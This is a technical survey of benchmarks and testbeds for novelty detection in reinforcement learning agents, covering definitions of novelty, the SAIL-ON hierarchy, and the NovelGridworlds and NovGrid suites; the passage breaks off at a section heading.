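# Benchmarks and testbeds for novelty detection in reinforcement learning agents

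## What a novelty test for a learning agent consists of

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns a task by trial and error, using a numerical reward. Training prepares it for one environment or range of environments, and it may not behave sensibly when that environment changes. A novelty test measures whether the agent, or a monitor attached to it, detects such a change. The experimenter trains the agent, alters the environment without announcing it, and checks when the agent or monitor reports a change and whether it raised any false alarms beforehand.

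An alarm is useful even when the agent has no good way to continue its task. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that parks at the side of the road when its situation stops resembling its training. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) usually refers to data unlike the training data, and much of the literature on novelty tests uses the term "OOD detection". Other authors write "anomaly detection" and often mean the same thing.

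### The yellow key and the blue key

The standard mathematical description of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes this process in discrete time steps. At each step the agent receives the current state and picks an action, and one step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. An episode is one complete run, such as a single game or trip through a maze.

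The environment responds to the agent's actions according to the transition function, p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. In many tasks the agent sees only part of the state, called its observation.

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates novelty with a small world of this kind, built on the MiniGrid package of gridworlds. The agent moves over square tiles, and the world contains a yellow key, a blue key, and a locked door with a goal behind it. According to *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (2021), MiniGrid's observation is a grid of numbers that gives the type, colour and status of the object on each tile. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick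 up, drop, toggle (which opens a door) and done. It receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so an agent that gets there in 20 of its 100 allowed steps earns 0.82.

During training, the yellow key opens the door, and the agent learns to fetch the key, walk to the door, toggle it, and go through. If state s is "facing the locked door with the yellow key in hand" and action a is "toggle", the transition function gives a probability of 1 that the door is open at the next step. After the change, that probability is 0, and the blue key opens the door instead. The tiles, the actions and the reward for reaching the goal stay the same. Balloch and colleagues write this change as a transformation of one decision process, M, into another, M′.

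The textbook treats everything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors. A smudged camera or a jammed wheel is therefore also a change to the environment, and benchmark builders often use such faults.

### From training to score

The first step is to train the agent until its policy is good. In the key world, a good policy reaches the goal quickly in nearly every episode.

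The second is to fit the detector, which may be part of the agent or a separate program that reads the record of what the agent saw and did. The detector is trained only on normal data, because a change it had already been trained on would no longer be novel. A common design learns to predict the next observation from the current observation and action. In the key world, it would learn that toggling with the yellow key turns "locked" into "open". Its prediction error at each step is the anomaly score, which measures how unusual the latest transition is, and an alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold. The threshold also has to be set from normal data. Nasvytis and colleagues, for example, set theirs so that about 1% of undisturbed episodes would trigger a false alarm.

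The test next includes a series of normal episodes, in which nothing has changed. These are needed to reveal false positives, because a detector that always raised an alarm would look perfect on a test with only novel episodes.

The experimenter then injects the novelty at a moment called the onset, which the agent must not be able to foresee. For this reason, Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, recommends random intervals. He also recommends averaging over tens of trials instead of using one long run. The onset can fall between episodes or within one. In SAIL-ON, a novelty research program run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2019 to 2023, a trial is a sequence of instances (whole games or episodes), and all instances from some point onwards are novel. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, describe how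 a second agent with no means of handling novelty goes through the same trial as a baseline, to show how much the change harms performance. Nasvytis and colleagues switch the anomaly on at a random time step within an episode and leave it on until the end.

The last step is to record any alarms and compare their timing with the onset. An alarm before the onset is a false positive. The detection delay is the time from the onset to the first alarm after it.

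Novelty tests differ in whether the agent keeps learning during the test. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) freezes the policy so that a shift in the data after the onset can be traced to the fault. Balloch and colleagues let the agent keep training because they want to see it recover. This makes detection harder, since changes in the agent's own behavior also alter the data.

### Detection, characterisation and adaptation

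Noticing a change is the first of several things a novelty test could require of an agent. DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), which announced the SAIL-ON program, quotes its manager, Ted Senator, as giving the order of steps as recognising that the world has changed, characterising how, adapting the response, and updating the model of the world. Langley similarly divides an agent into parts for monitoring, diagnosis and repair.

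In the key world, detection means recognising only that something has changed. Characterisation means also working out that the yellow key has stopped working and the blue one has started, or at least that the change affects the keys and not, say, the agent's own movement. Adaptation means getting through the door again about as quickly as before.

The evidence suggests that these do not each depend on the one before. Balloch and colleagues tested the key change on a 6×6 grid with an agent trained by proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm. After 500,000 steps of practice, a little under 2,000 episodes, the keys switched and the agent's reward collapsed. Over about 300,000 further steps, the reward recovered and levelled off at around 0.8. The agent had no detector and adapted slowly by continuing to learn from reward.

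SAIL-ON's organisers came to a similar view after three rounds of evaluating many agents. Holder and colleagues report that performance after a novelty did not depend directly on detecting it accurately, and that being able to characterise novelties did not significantly help agents adapt to them. Some agents' performance barely dropped, because their way of playing did not rely on the detail that had changed.

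Task performance is therefore a poor substitute for a direct measure of detection. An agent can regain its reward without having detected anything, and its reward can hold steady through a real change. Benchmarks that report both detection and task performance still have to record and score the agent's alarm separately.

### Why an agent is not tested like an image classifier

Novelty detection has a longer history in image classification, where the detector decides whether an image belongs to any class the classifier knows, and the experimenter supplies every input. In reinforcement learning, as Mittag and colleagues stress, each action alters the next state, so the agent's policy helps generate the data the detector must work on.

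In the blue key example, the observation on the first step after the onset is exactly what it would have been before the change, with two keys, a locked door and a goal. The first evidence appears when the agent has carried the yellow key to the door and the toggle action fails to open it. If the walk takes twelve steps, no detector could justifiably raise an alarm before then, and the same detector would look worse with a slower agent.

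A change can also stay hidden permanently. Suppose the blue key begins to work and the yellow key keeps working. The trained agent never touches the blue key, so it meets only observations and transitions it met in training. Balloch and colleagues describe a similar case in which a locked door becomes unlocked, and an agent that has stopped exploring may go on fetching a key it does not need. Holder and colleagues count the ability to actively seek information as one of the basic differences between interactive and perceptual tasks. An agent could try the blue key occasionally, but that takes time, and a test of such an agent measures its exploration as much as its detector.

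Other changes appear only in the effects of particular actions. Mittag and colleagues built a fault of this kind for LunarLander, a simulated landing craft with four engine commands. After onset, the fault exaggerates the craft's movement only on steps when the policy fires the main engine. They scored eight detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous moment gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, where 0.5 is chance. The best detector reached 0.64 on this fault, against 0.999 for the best detector on plain sensor noise. The detector that reached 0.64 takes the action into account when it predicts the next state, and was expected to suit this kind of fault.

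The loop between action and observation sometimes helps detection as well. When the same authors jammed the lander's engine control, the craft soon drifted into states it had seldom or never visited in training, and a detector based on how common such data had been in normal runs reached 0.92.

The type of novelty restricts how an experimenter can inject it. The experimenter can add static noise to a recorded episode (post-hoc injection), at least if the detector is tested only on the recording. A stuck engine requires live injection, in which the agent acts in the altered environment, because everything that happens later depends on the engine.

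### Outliers, continual learning and novelty bonuses

Three neighbouring ideas share some of the vocabulary.

An outlier is a single odd case in a world that is otherwise the same, such as one garbled observation. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests for outliers on Atari games. It gives the detector a balanced set of normal and abnormal game states and counts how many it classifies correctly. A novelty like the one in the key world, by contrast, changes what is normal from then on. Langley's definition of the problem likewise assumes changes that are sudden, unannounced and reasonably stable. The distinction affects detector design. A lasting change keeps producing evidence, so a detector can add up anomaly scores over many steps and find a shift too slight to show in any one of them, which it can't do with a single outlier.

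Continual (or lifelong) learning means acquiring a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) also uses MiniGrid, but as a curriculum of ten tasks. Balloch and colleagues point out that continual learners usually know where one task ends and the next begins, and that they are evaluated on the old tasks as well as the new. In a novelty test, the agent isn't told when the world changes, because the test measures whether it can detect the change, and afterwards it is evaluated only in the new world.

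The "novelty bonus" is part of training. When rewards are rare, as in a maze with a reward only at the exit, an agent may wander for a long time without learning anything. Designers therefore add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020), a survey, discusses this technique as curiosity learning. An agent in the key world might earn such a bonus the first time it enters a far corner, which is new to the agent even though the world has not changed. The methods for computing these bonuses and for detecting novelty still overlap, and the survey suggests borrowing in both directions.

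### From scattered tests to benchmark suites

Early tests were introduced alongside particular methods. Nasvytis and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, Sedlmeier and colleagues proposed the first practical method for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in reinforcement learning, which used the agent's uncertainty about its actions as the anomaly score. *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) included a test with 10,000 normal steps followed by 10,000 steps that each had an anomaly in the reward or the policy. Results from such tests are hard to compare because each test uses its own environment and defines change differently.

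DARPA announced SAIL-ON on 14 February 2019 and posted the call for proposals a month later. Senator illustrated the idea with a game of chess whose rules change midway, so that the board grows or rooks start to move like bishops. The program selected ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them, with a firewall between the two groups. Holder and colleagues explain that the firewall was needed because the same people had often designed and evaluated the agents, so the intended surprises were not surprising. In a November 2019 paper, Langley proposed plotting performance over time with the onset of each novelty marked, and called the result a novelty response curve.

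Two groups of reusable test suites appeared in 2021 and 2022. The gridworld suites, NovelGridworlds (2021) and NovGrid (2022), let researchers add novelties to a small world and study both detection and recovery. NovGrid was funded by DARPA and came with eleven ready-made novelties. The control suites came from research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro varied gravity in two simple physics tasks and added noise to images from the game Pong, and Danesh and Fern added several kinds of sensor noise to seven classic environments. In 2023, Haider and colleagues added four control tasks in which the physics changes instead of the sensors.

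Work since 2024 has mostly tried to make these tests harder to pass by accident. Nasvytis and colleagues objected that the usual disturbances were either independent from one step to the next or constant in time, whereas dirt on a lens produces errors that are correlated over time. When they kept the amount of noise fixed and changed only its correlation over time, a leading detector's performance fell close to chance in most settings. In 2026, Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault under one protocol. They present this as a controlled comparison and do not claim it is the first benchmark of its kind. The results published so far cover one environment, LunarLander, and one trained policy.

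## Deciding what counts as a novelty

A tester's definition of novelty determines which alarms count as correct. The main definitions all count a switch from a yellow key to a blue key as novel, at least for an agent that trained only with the yellow one. They differ on whether failing cameras, new actions and changed goals count, and on whether the same change can be novel for one agent and familiar to another.

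### Novelty relative to an agent

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, compare the present state of the world with every state the agent has met before. The agent never sees the world state, w, directly. A perceptual operator, P, which includes the sensors and any processing outside the agent, turns w into an observation, x = P(w). The experience tensor, E, records every world state the agent has experienced. It is external to the agent, so it includes states the agent has forgotten. A dissimilarity function, D, measures how much two states differ for the purposes of the task, and a threshold, δ, sets how much difference to tolerate.

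They use these pieces to define three kinds of novelty:

- **World novelty:** a world state w′ is novel if min D_w(w, w′) > δ_w, where the minimum runs over every w in E. In other words, w′ is too different from everything on record.
- **Observation novelty:** the test is the same, but D_o compares the states after the perceptual operator has acted on them.
- **Agent novelty:** the agent cannot match the observation to any state it recognises, or assigns it to a special "novel" state.

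An agent novelty is in effect whatever the agent flags as novel. Boult and colleagues also name the combinations of world, observation and agent novelty. A "unanimous" novelty is novel in all three senses. An "imperceptible" novelty changes the world without producing an observation novelty, and an "ignored" novelty is one the agent does not flag. A "faux" novelty is an observation or agent novelty without any world novelty.

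The tester has to supply D and δ, and these choices strongly affect what counts as a novelty. Boult and colleagues work through the example of CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The world state includes gravity, the masses, the length of the pole and the force of a push, but the agent observes only the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. To compare two worlds, Boult and colleagues put both in the same observed state, apply the same action, and measure the squared difference between the results. They average this difference over the states that come up in the second world, using the actions that would be best in the first. Measuring the distance between two states directly would not work well, because the result depends on the choice of units and two episodes in the same world can start from different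 positions.

In the key world, the two versions differ only when the agent toggles. Suppose a mismatch counts as 1 and the comparison covers a twelve-step walk and one toggle. The average is then 1/13, or about 0.08, which counts as a novelty if δ is 0.05 but not if it is 0.1. Comparing single observations would reveal nothing new when the agent toggles, because it has often stood at a locked door with the yellow key in hand.

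*A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) defines something as novel for an agent if the agent cannot recall experiencing it and cannot derive it from its knowledge. Forgetting can therefore make a thing novel again, though not under Boult and colleagues' definition. If an agent has never seen a green key but knows that keys open doors of their own colour, it can work out what a green key does, so the key is not novel. A thing still counts as novel if the agent could derive it in principle but would need too long in practice.

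*NovelGridworlds*, by Goel, Tatiya and colleagues, borrows this definition for its benchmark, but its list of novelties doesn't depend on what any particular agent knows. It counts any change to the set of states, the set of actions or the transition function as a novelty, and sorts these changes into three classes. An object novelty introduces a new object, an attribute novelty changes how an existing thing behaves, and an action novelty changes the agent's actions.

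I suspect this is partly because derivability is hard to check.

Muhammad and colleagues built an agent that reasons with explicit facts and rules, so an experimenter can at least ask whether a statement follows from them. A trained neural network has no such explicit facts and rules. In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues write the condition for novelty as K ⊬ ν, meaning that the agent's knowledge K does not yield the representation ν. They let K include a network's weights, but a tester would still have to decide which network outputs count as a derivation.

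*RAPid-Learn* (2022) uses much the same definition but also assumes that the novelty makes the agent's plan fail. A test built on that assumption excludes helpful and harmless changes.

### Novelty as a difference between environments

NovGrid defines a novelty as a transformation of one decision process, M, into another, M′. Balloch and colleagues hold the number of actions, the size and shape of the observations, and the agent's mission constant, leaving changes of goal to research on continual and multitask learning. They treat the agent's sensors and the preconditions and effects of its actions as part of the environment. They classify changes by whether they concern objects or actions, and by whether they concern a property of one thing (unary) or a relation between several (non-unary).

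*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) defines a novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of which agent encounters it or when it appears. It describes environments in T-SAL, a formal language modelled on automated planning languages, and divides the possible edits into two families. The thirty R-transformations change the dynamics, for example by adding a precondition to an action or removing an event. T-transformations change how the environment generates its scenarios, including the starting states and how it calculates performance. In CartPole, for example, a few edits give each agent a limited supply of pushing force. A tester can publish the exact edits so that another laboratory can repeat them.

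Boult and colleagues object to this kind of approach on principle, arguing that any fixed set of transformations is itself a closed world, so a theory that generates novelties must be incomplete. That seems right, but a benchmark has to contain particular novelties whatever theory its builders hold. The objection mainly limits how far a tester can generalise from a good score.

Nasvytis and colleagues classify changes by where they enter the loop between agent and environment. A sensory anomaly changes only the agent's observations, while a semantic anomaly changes the environment's transition function. For example, adding random noise to the observations creates a sensory anomaly, but adding the same noise to the state before the next transition creates a semantic one. They call detecting either kind "generalised out-of-distribution detection".

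The terms "sensory anomaly" and "semantic anomaly" are adapted from supervised learning, where a sensory shift affects only the inputs and a semantic shift affects the labels. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so a semantic anomaly changes the environment's dynamics instead. A sensory anomaly can hide part of the state, which turns the task into a partially observable Markov decision process.

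### The SAIL-ON hierarchy

SAIL-ON's organisers wanted categories that would apply to every domain in the program, from board games to image recognition. Holder and colleagues give the final version, with examples from chess:

| Group | Type | What is new | Chess example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | Things without goals | The board has more columns |
| | Agents | Entities with goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
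| | Actions | The behavior of an external agent | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Static properties of how entities relate | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| | Interactions | Dynamic properties of behavior that affects several entities | Capturing a piece also removes the capturing piece |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | Elements that do not depend on specific entities | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
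| | Goals | The objectives of external agents | A player must capture one of each type of piece to win |
| | Events | Changes of state that no agent directly chose | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The name "hierarchy" is historical, and Molineaux and colleagues say that the types need not form a hierarchy. The list has also changed. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) applied an earlier version, which had "rules" in place of "environment", to a simulated fighter jet that has to destroy an ammunition store while avoiding missiles.

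The designers intended each novelty to belong to only one type, but Chadwick and colleagues found that some fitted several, and chose the best fit. Molineaux and colleagues report that groups applied the informal definitions differently, and wrote a formal test for each type in response. These tests do not fully solve the problem, because the result can depend on how a designer describes the environment.

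In the key world, two changes that the agent would experience in exactly the same way can be classified differently, depending on how the designer encoded the rule for opening doors. One designer might record "this key opens this door" as a fact about the pair. Changing that fact is a T-transformation, and it passes the formal test for a relation novelty, which requires a static property involving at least two entities. Another designer might write a condition on the key's colour into the toggle action. Changing that condition is an R-transformation, and it doesn't qualify as a relation novelty because colour is a property of a single object.

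### Effects on the task

A tester may care more about whether a change helps or hurts the agent than about what changed. NovGrid labels novelties by comparing the best solutions before and after the novelty appears. A barrier novelty makes the best solution longer, as when a door that needed one key now needs two. A shortcut makes it shorter, as when a locked door becomes unlocked. A delta leaves its length the same, as when the door needs a different key.

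The blue-key change is a delta, yet the reward of Balloch and colleagues' agent collapsed after it. The label describes how the new task compares with the old one, not how the change affects a policy that suited only the old task.

NovelGridworlds classifies novelties as beneficial, detrimental or irrelevant. An axe that doubles the yield from breaking things is beneficial, a fence around needed items is detrimental, and a spring with no use in the task is irrelevant. The blue-key change would most naturally count as detrimental, because the agent has to overcome it to finish the task.

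Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues classify novelties by their effect on the agent's plans. A novelty is prohibitive if every plan the agent can form from its present knowledge fails, but it could form a working plan if it knew about the novelty. It is obstructive if it makes one of the agent's action routines fail. It is beneficial if knowing about it allows a shorter plan, and a nuisance if knowing about it does not. For an agent that knows only the yellow key, the blue-key change is both prohibitive and obstructive.

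Boult and colleagues measure a novelty's effect by regret, the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best possible action. They call a novelty with minimal regret "managed". In their CartPole experiments, an agent that was near-optimal for the original world balanced the pole just as well after reasonable changes to gravity or pole length, even though it still assumed the old values. A sideways force on the cart made the agent perform worse, and larger forces did more harm.

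They use "nuisance" in a different sense from the one above, to mean that regret calculated from the full world state disagrees significantly with regret calculated from observations. Chadwick and colleagues cite them in suggesting that a missile with a range of 51 km might be a nuisance novelty for an agent that expects at most 50 km, because the difference would probably not matter. By the original definitions, "managed" seems the better word.

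### The blue key and the failing camera

Suppose the agent's camera starts returning a corrupted picture at the onset, and nothing else changes. The schemes classify this fault and the blue-key change as follows, though some placements are inferences from the definitions because the original papers do not discuss both cases.

| Scheme | Blue-key change | Failing camera |
|---|---|---|
| World, observation and agent novelty | World novelty; also an observation novelty if D compares transitions | Observation novelty without world novelty, so "faux" |
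| NovelGridworlds | Attribute; detrimental | Fits none of the three classes well; detrimental if the agent needs the picture |
| NovGrid | Object, non-unary; delta | Sensors belong to the environment, but none of the eleven ready-made novelties is a sensor fault; delta, since the best route is unchanged |
| R- and T-transformations | Either, depending on the description | T-SAL cannot express it |
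| SAIL-ON hierarchy | Relations, on the most natural description | Relations if the sensor sends no data, interactions if it sends false data |
| Sensory and semantic anomalies | Semantic | Sensory |

The camera is the hardest case to classify. The SAIL-ON entry follows Chadwick and colleagues, who classified broken sensors the same way for their fighter jet. Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that the formal language in their version of the hierarchy does not describe what an agent can observe, so it cannot represent a sensor that stops working, even though the informal hierarchy includes that fault.

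Boult and colleagues apply the label "faux" both when a transmission glitch corrupts the view of a familiar scene and when the agent flags an ordinary observation. Only the second is a detector error in the usual sense. A tester who counted all faux novelties as false alarms would penalise an agent for reporting a broken camera, which is what detectors are meant to do in many of the control suites.

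NovelGridworlds has a novelty called "jump", which gives the agent a new action that moves it two blocks forward. NovGrid's rules exclude this because the number of actions must stay the same. They do allow an action that had no effect before the novelty's onset to gain one afterwards, so a tester could include a dummy action during training and turn it into a jump later. Including the dummy action from the start also avoids a practical problem, since a policy network with seven outputs cannot choose an eighth action.

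In SAIL-ON, "actions" means the behavior of other agents, and the formal test by Molineaux and colleagues excludes changes to actions that the tested agent can perform itself. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) uses the SAIL-ON label but describes action novelty as a change in the action space, or in the preconditions or effects of actions. Results on "action novelty" in two papers may therefore concern quite different kinds of change.

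Researchers also disagree about whether a changed goal counts as a novelty. NovGrid excludes changed goals. SAIL-ON includes the goals of other agents, and Chadwick and colleagues argue that changing the tested agent's own goal would defeat the experiment's purpose. But the chess example in the final hierarchy changes what counts as winning, and the formal test for a goal novelty is whether the performance calculation has changed. Under the definitions of Nasvytis and colleagues, a change in reward alone is neither sensory nor semantic. A tester who includes such changes needs a detector that monitors reward, because they may not show up in the states and transitions.

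### Which alarms are false

The central dispute is whether novelty is a property of the world or a relation between the world and an agent. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues argue that it is a relation. They point out that the same mass spectrometer may be novel to a patient and familiar to the doctor who uses it. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) also treats novelty as specific to an agent.

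Molineaux and colleagues reply that defining novelty relative to an agent's experience makes comparison impossible, because two agents face the same novelty only if they have had identical experiences. If novelty is a difference between environments, a tester can give both agents the same change and compare the results. Molineaux and colleagues accept that the relative definition is useful for describing how well prepared a particular agent is, so the disagreement is partly about purpose, but it also affects the scores.

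In the key world, one agent might train only with a working yellow key, while another trains in episodes where sometimes the yellow key works and sometimes the blue one, and learns to try both. At the onset, the blue key becomes the only one that works, and the second agent opens the door without raising an alarm. This agent has missed the novelty if novelty is a difference between environments, but if novelty depends on experience, it was right not to raise an alarm, because it had already trained in episodes where the blue key worked. Even this depends on D, since Boult and colleagues allow a tester to count a change in how often things occur as a novelty.

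The opposite problem arises when an agent enters a corner of the maze that it never visited in training. The environment hasn't changed, so an alarm is false on the environmental view. It may be correct on the view of Muhammad and colleagues, if the agent has not seen the corner and could not have inferred what it contains. The alarm would be false under the CartPole dissimilarity measure, which is zero for any two states from the same world.

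It can also be unclear whether a rare event counts as a novelty. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning* distinguishes novelty from surprise, which is an event that the agent's knowledge makes very unlikely in that context. Outliers, anomalies and novelties can all cause surprise. If a door in the normal world jams once in a thousand attempts, a detector that relies on prediction error may raise an alarm when the door jams. Muhammad and colleagues note that a failed prediction clearly shows missing knowledge in a deterministic world, but in a random one it may only mean that the agent has estimated the probabilities badly.

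An agent may never encounter some changes, such as a blue key that starts to work while the yellow one keeps working. A tester who relies only on the environmental definition counts these as missed novelties. The category of imperceptible novelty lets the tester report them separately.

Novelty can also be defined by harm. Holder and colleagues characterise open-world AI by sudden, unannounced changes that degrade an agent's performance. Taken literally, this would make an alarm false whenever the agent coped easily with the change, as the CartPole agent did when gravity changed. SAIL-ON instead scored alarms against the onset of the novelty, whether or not performance fell.

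For a benchmark that compares several agents, the best default is probably to count the change injected into the environment as the novelty, because the experimenter knows when it happened and the onset is the same for every agent. The experimenter should also record whether each agent's training already included the changed condition, and when the agent first encountered evidence of the change. Otherwise, a missed alarm could mean that the detector failed, that the agent was already prepared, or that it had not yet encountered the change.

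## Building the test in a gridworld: NovelGridworlds, NovGrid and NovelGym

In a gridworld, experimenters can fairly easily record when a change happened and when the agent first encountered it, because the world is a small array of tiles with rules they can read and edit. Three public suites add novelties to gridworlds. NovelGridworlds (2021) and NovelGym (2024), both led by researchers at Tufts University, use crafting tasks modelled on the video game Minecraft. NovGrid (2022), from Georgia Tech, adds novelties to an existing package of small mazes. Only NovelGridworlds came with a score for detection, which Goel and colleagues applied to a planning program, not a learning agent.

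### NovelGridworlds

Each NovelGridworlds task takes place on a square grid, 10 by 10 by default, surrounded by an unbreakable wall. The agent moves around, breaks objects to collect them, and crafts them into other items at a crafting table. In the simplest task, it collects three sticks and three strings and crafts a bow. A harder version starts from logs and wool, so the agent first has to make planks from the logs, sticks from the planks, and string from the wool. In the other two tasks, the agent crafts a pogo stick from four sticks, two planks and one piece of rubber. The rubber comes from a log with a tree tap beside it. The easier version supplies the tap, but in the harder one the agent has to craft and place it.

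The suite has twelve novelties. Besides the axe, fence, spring and jump described earlier, they include:

- **Break increase:** breaking an object yields two of it instead of one.
- **Extract increase and decrease:** extracting a material yields more or less than before.
- **Fire wall:** the outer wall turns to fire, and an agent that goes near it dies.
- **Action remapping:** the effects of the actions are in a new random order, so "turn left" might move the agent forward.
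- **Chop:** a new action doubles the yield from breakable objects.
- **Axe to break:** the agent can break things only while holding a new object, an axe.

The twelfth novelty is an arrow that has no use in the task. The paper counts twelve novelties for every task, although the arrow appears only in the bow tasks and the spring only in the pogo stick tasks.

The tester injects a novelty by loading the altered environment from a chosen episode onwards. The 2021 version lets the tester combine several novelties in one task, but it doesn't support novelties that begin or vary partway through an episode.

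Goel and colleagues tested two agents. The first was a planner, a program that has an explicit description of what each action requires and does, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. They tested it on every task with three novelties: the fence, the axe, and the arrow or spring. Each run lasted ten episodes, with the novelty starting at the sixth. The planner reached the goal in every episode and detected every novelty.

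A 100% detection rate is less impressive than it sounds. All three novelties add a new kind of object, and the planner receives the state of the world as structured text. A program that compared the objects in that text with a stored list could probably have done as well. The detection metric, M3, records only whether the agent reports the novelty. The suite doesn't measure detection delay or false positives, so a planner that reported a novelty in every episode would also score 100%.

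The other two metrics measure task performance. M1 is the total cost of the agent's actions after the novelty divided by the cost before it, and M2 is the number of steps the agent takes to finish. The fence raised the planner's costs by 16% to 82%, depending on the task. M1 stayed between 0.99 and 1.02 with the axe, which should have lowered it. Fetching the axe used up most of the savings, and in some episodes the planner never used it.

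The second agent was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the same algorithm that Balloch and colleagues used for the key change. It sensed the distance to objects along eight directions and received a list of its inventory. It earned 10 points for collecting an ingredient and 50 for crafting the bow, and lost 1 point on all other steps. Goel and colleagues trained it on the simplest bow task, introduced a novelty after 2 million steps, and let it train for another 2 million. They ran ten such trials and tested the final model from each for 25 episodes.

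| Condition | Episodes in which the learner crafted the bow (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Before novelty (at 1.8 million steps) | 92.0% ± 20.8 |
| Action remapping (at 4 million steps) | 80.0% ± 40.0 |
| Break increase (at 4 million steps) | 29.2% ± 19.6 |
| Fire wall (at 4 million steps) | 0% ± 0 |

The most surprising result is for break increase, which is supposed to help the agent. The learner's reward rose while its success rate fell by more than 60 percentage points, so a tester who tracked only the reward would have concluded that it was coping well. Goel and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to hoard ingredients for the 10-point rewards instead of finishing the bow. If so, the novelty exposed a weakness in the reward function.

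Results for action remapping varied widely between trials, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 40. Ten trials would give those figures if eight succeeded completely and two failed completely. The learner had only five actions, so the random shuffle may have swapped just two of them in some trials. When every action changed, the learner's reward fell to almost −150 and then recovered within about 200,000 steps.

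None of these figures measures detection. The learner had no way to report a novelty, and M3 applies only to the planner. Goel and colleagues chose not to test the learner on new objects, although they classify the fire wall as partly an object novelty. They left this as an open challenge because adding an item to a learner's state space is particularly hard. The planner and the learner were tested on different novelties, so the results can't show which copes better with change.

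### Injecting a novelty with NovGrid

NovGrid builds on MiniGrid, a package of small, fast gridworlds that Chevalier-Boisvert, Willems and Pal released in 2018. In a standard MiniGrid world, a key opens doors of its own colour, stepping into lava ends the episode without reward, and every action has a predictable effect. NovGrid changes such rules through a wrapper, which is code that can alter what passes between the agent and the environment. It also works with other researchers' MiniGrid environments.

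For the change from a yellow key to a blue key, the injection works like this:

1. The tester chooses a wrapper class for the novelty, or writes one. It must contain a replacement grid generator, `_post_novelty_gen_grid`. Here the replacement builds a room whose door opens only to the blue key.
2. The tester wraps an ordinary MiniGrid environment in this class and sets `novelty_injection_episode` to, say, 2,000.
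3. Training begins. At the start of each episode MiniGrid calls its `reset` function, which calls `_gen_grid` to lay out the walls, keys and door. The wrapper leaves this alone and keeps track of the episodes.
4. At episode 2,000 the wrapper switches to `_post_novelty_reset` and the replacement grid generator. The agent receives an observation of the usual size and shape, with no message that anything has changed.
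5. All later episodes use the new functions, so the change is permanent.

NovGrid supplies its own versions of doors and other objects because the standard ones don't support the new rules. The rules change at a reset, so the novelty always begins between episodes. A tester who wanted the key to stop working while the agent was carrying it to the door would have to write extra code.

Balloch and colleagues provide eleven sample novelties, which vary greatly in how soon an agent could notice them. I inferred the last column of this table from the novelties' descriptions and from what a MiniGrid observation contains, which includes a door's status.

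| Novelty | What changes | First possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GoalLocationChange | The goal moves | The agent sees the goal in a new place |
| DoorLockToggle | A locked door becomes unlocked, or the reverse | The agent sees the door |
| DoorKeyChange | A different key opens the door | The agent tries the old key |
| DoorNumKeys | The door needs two keys instead of one | The agent tries one key |
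| ImperviousToLava | Lava becomes harmless | The agent steps into lava |
| ActionRepetition | An action works only after repeated commands | The agent gives the command once |
| ForwardMovementSpeed | The agent moves two tiles at a time | The agent moves forward |
| ActionRadius | The agent can pick things up from further away | The agent tries to do so |
| ColorRestriction | The agent can handle only objects of one colour | The agent tries to handle another colour |
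| Burdening | Carrying something alters the agent's movement | The agent moves |
| TransitionDeterminism | Actions sometimes fail to have their usual effect | An action goes wrong |

A detector could detect the change in movement speed on the agent's first step forward, but it might never detect that lava has become harmless, because a well-trained agent has learned to avoid it. Average detection delay over all eleven novelties would therefore depend as much on the agent's behavior as on its detector.

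NovGrid has four built-in metrics, all of them about adaptation:

- **Resilience** is the trained agent's performance in the changed world before it learns anything more, minus the performance of an agent that acts at random.
- **One-shot adaptive performance** is the agent's performance after a single episode in the changed world.
- **Adaptive efficiency** is the number of steps the agent takes to converge again.
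- **Asymptotic adaptive performance** is the level at which its performance finally settles, compared with the random agent.

Balloch and colleagues illustrated these with their PPO agent from the key change, which had a resilience of 0.0531 and a one-shot performance of 0.22. Because the random agent never earned any reward in this task, that resilience means the trained agent's old policy had become almost useless. Balloch and colleagues present the agent as a lower bound for later methods to beat.

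NovGrid left metrics for detection and characterisation to future work. To measure detection on it, a tester has to attach a detector and score its alarms separately, as a later study of world models did.

### How exploration affects what an agent finds

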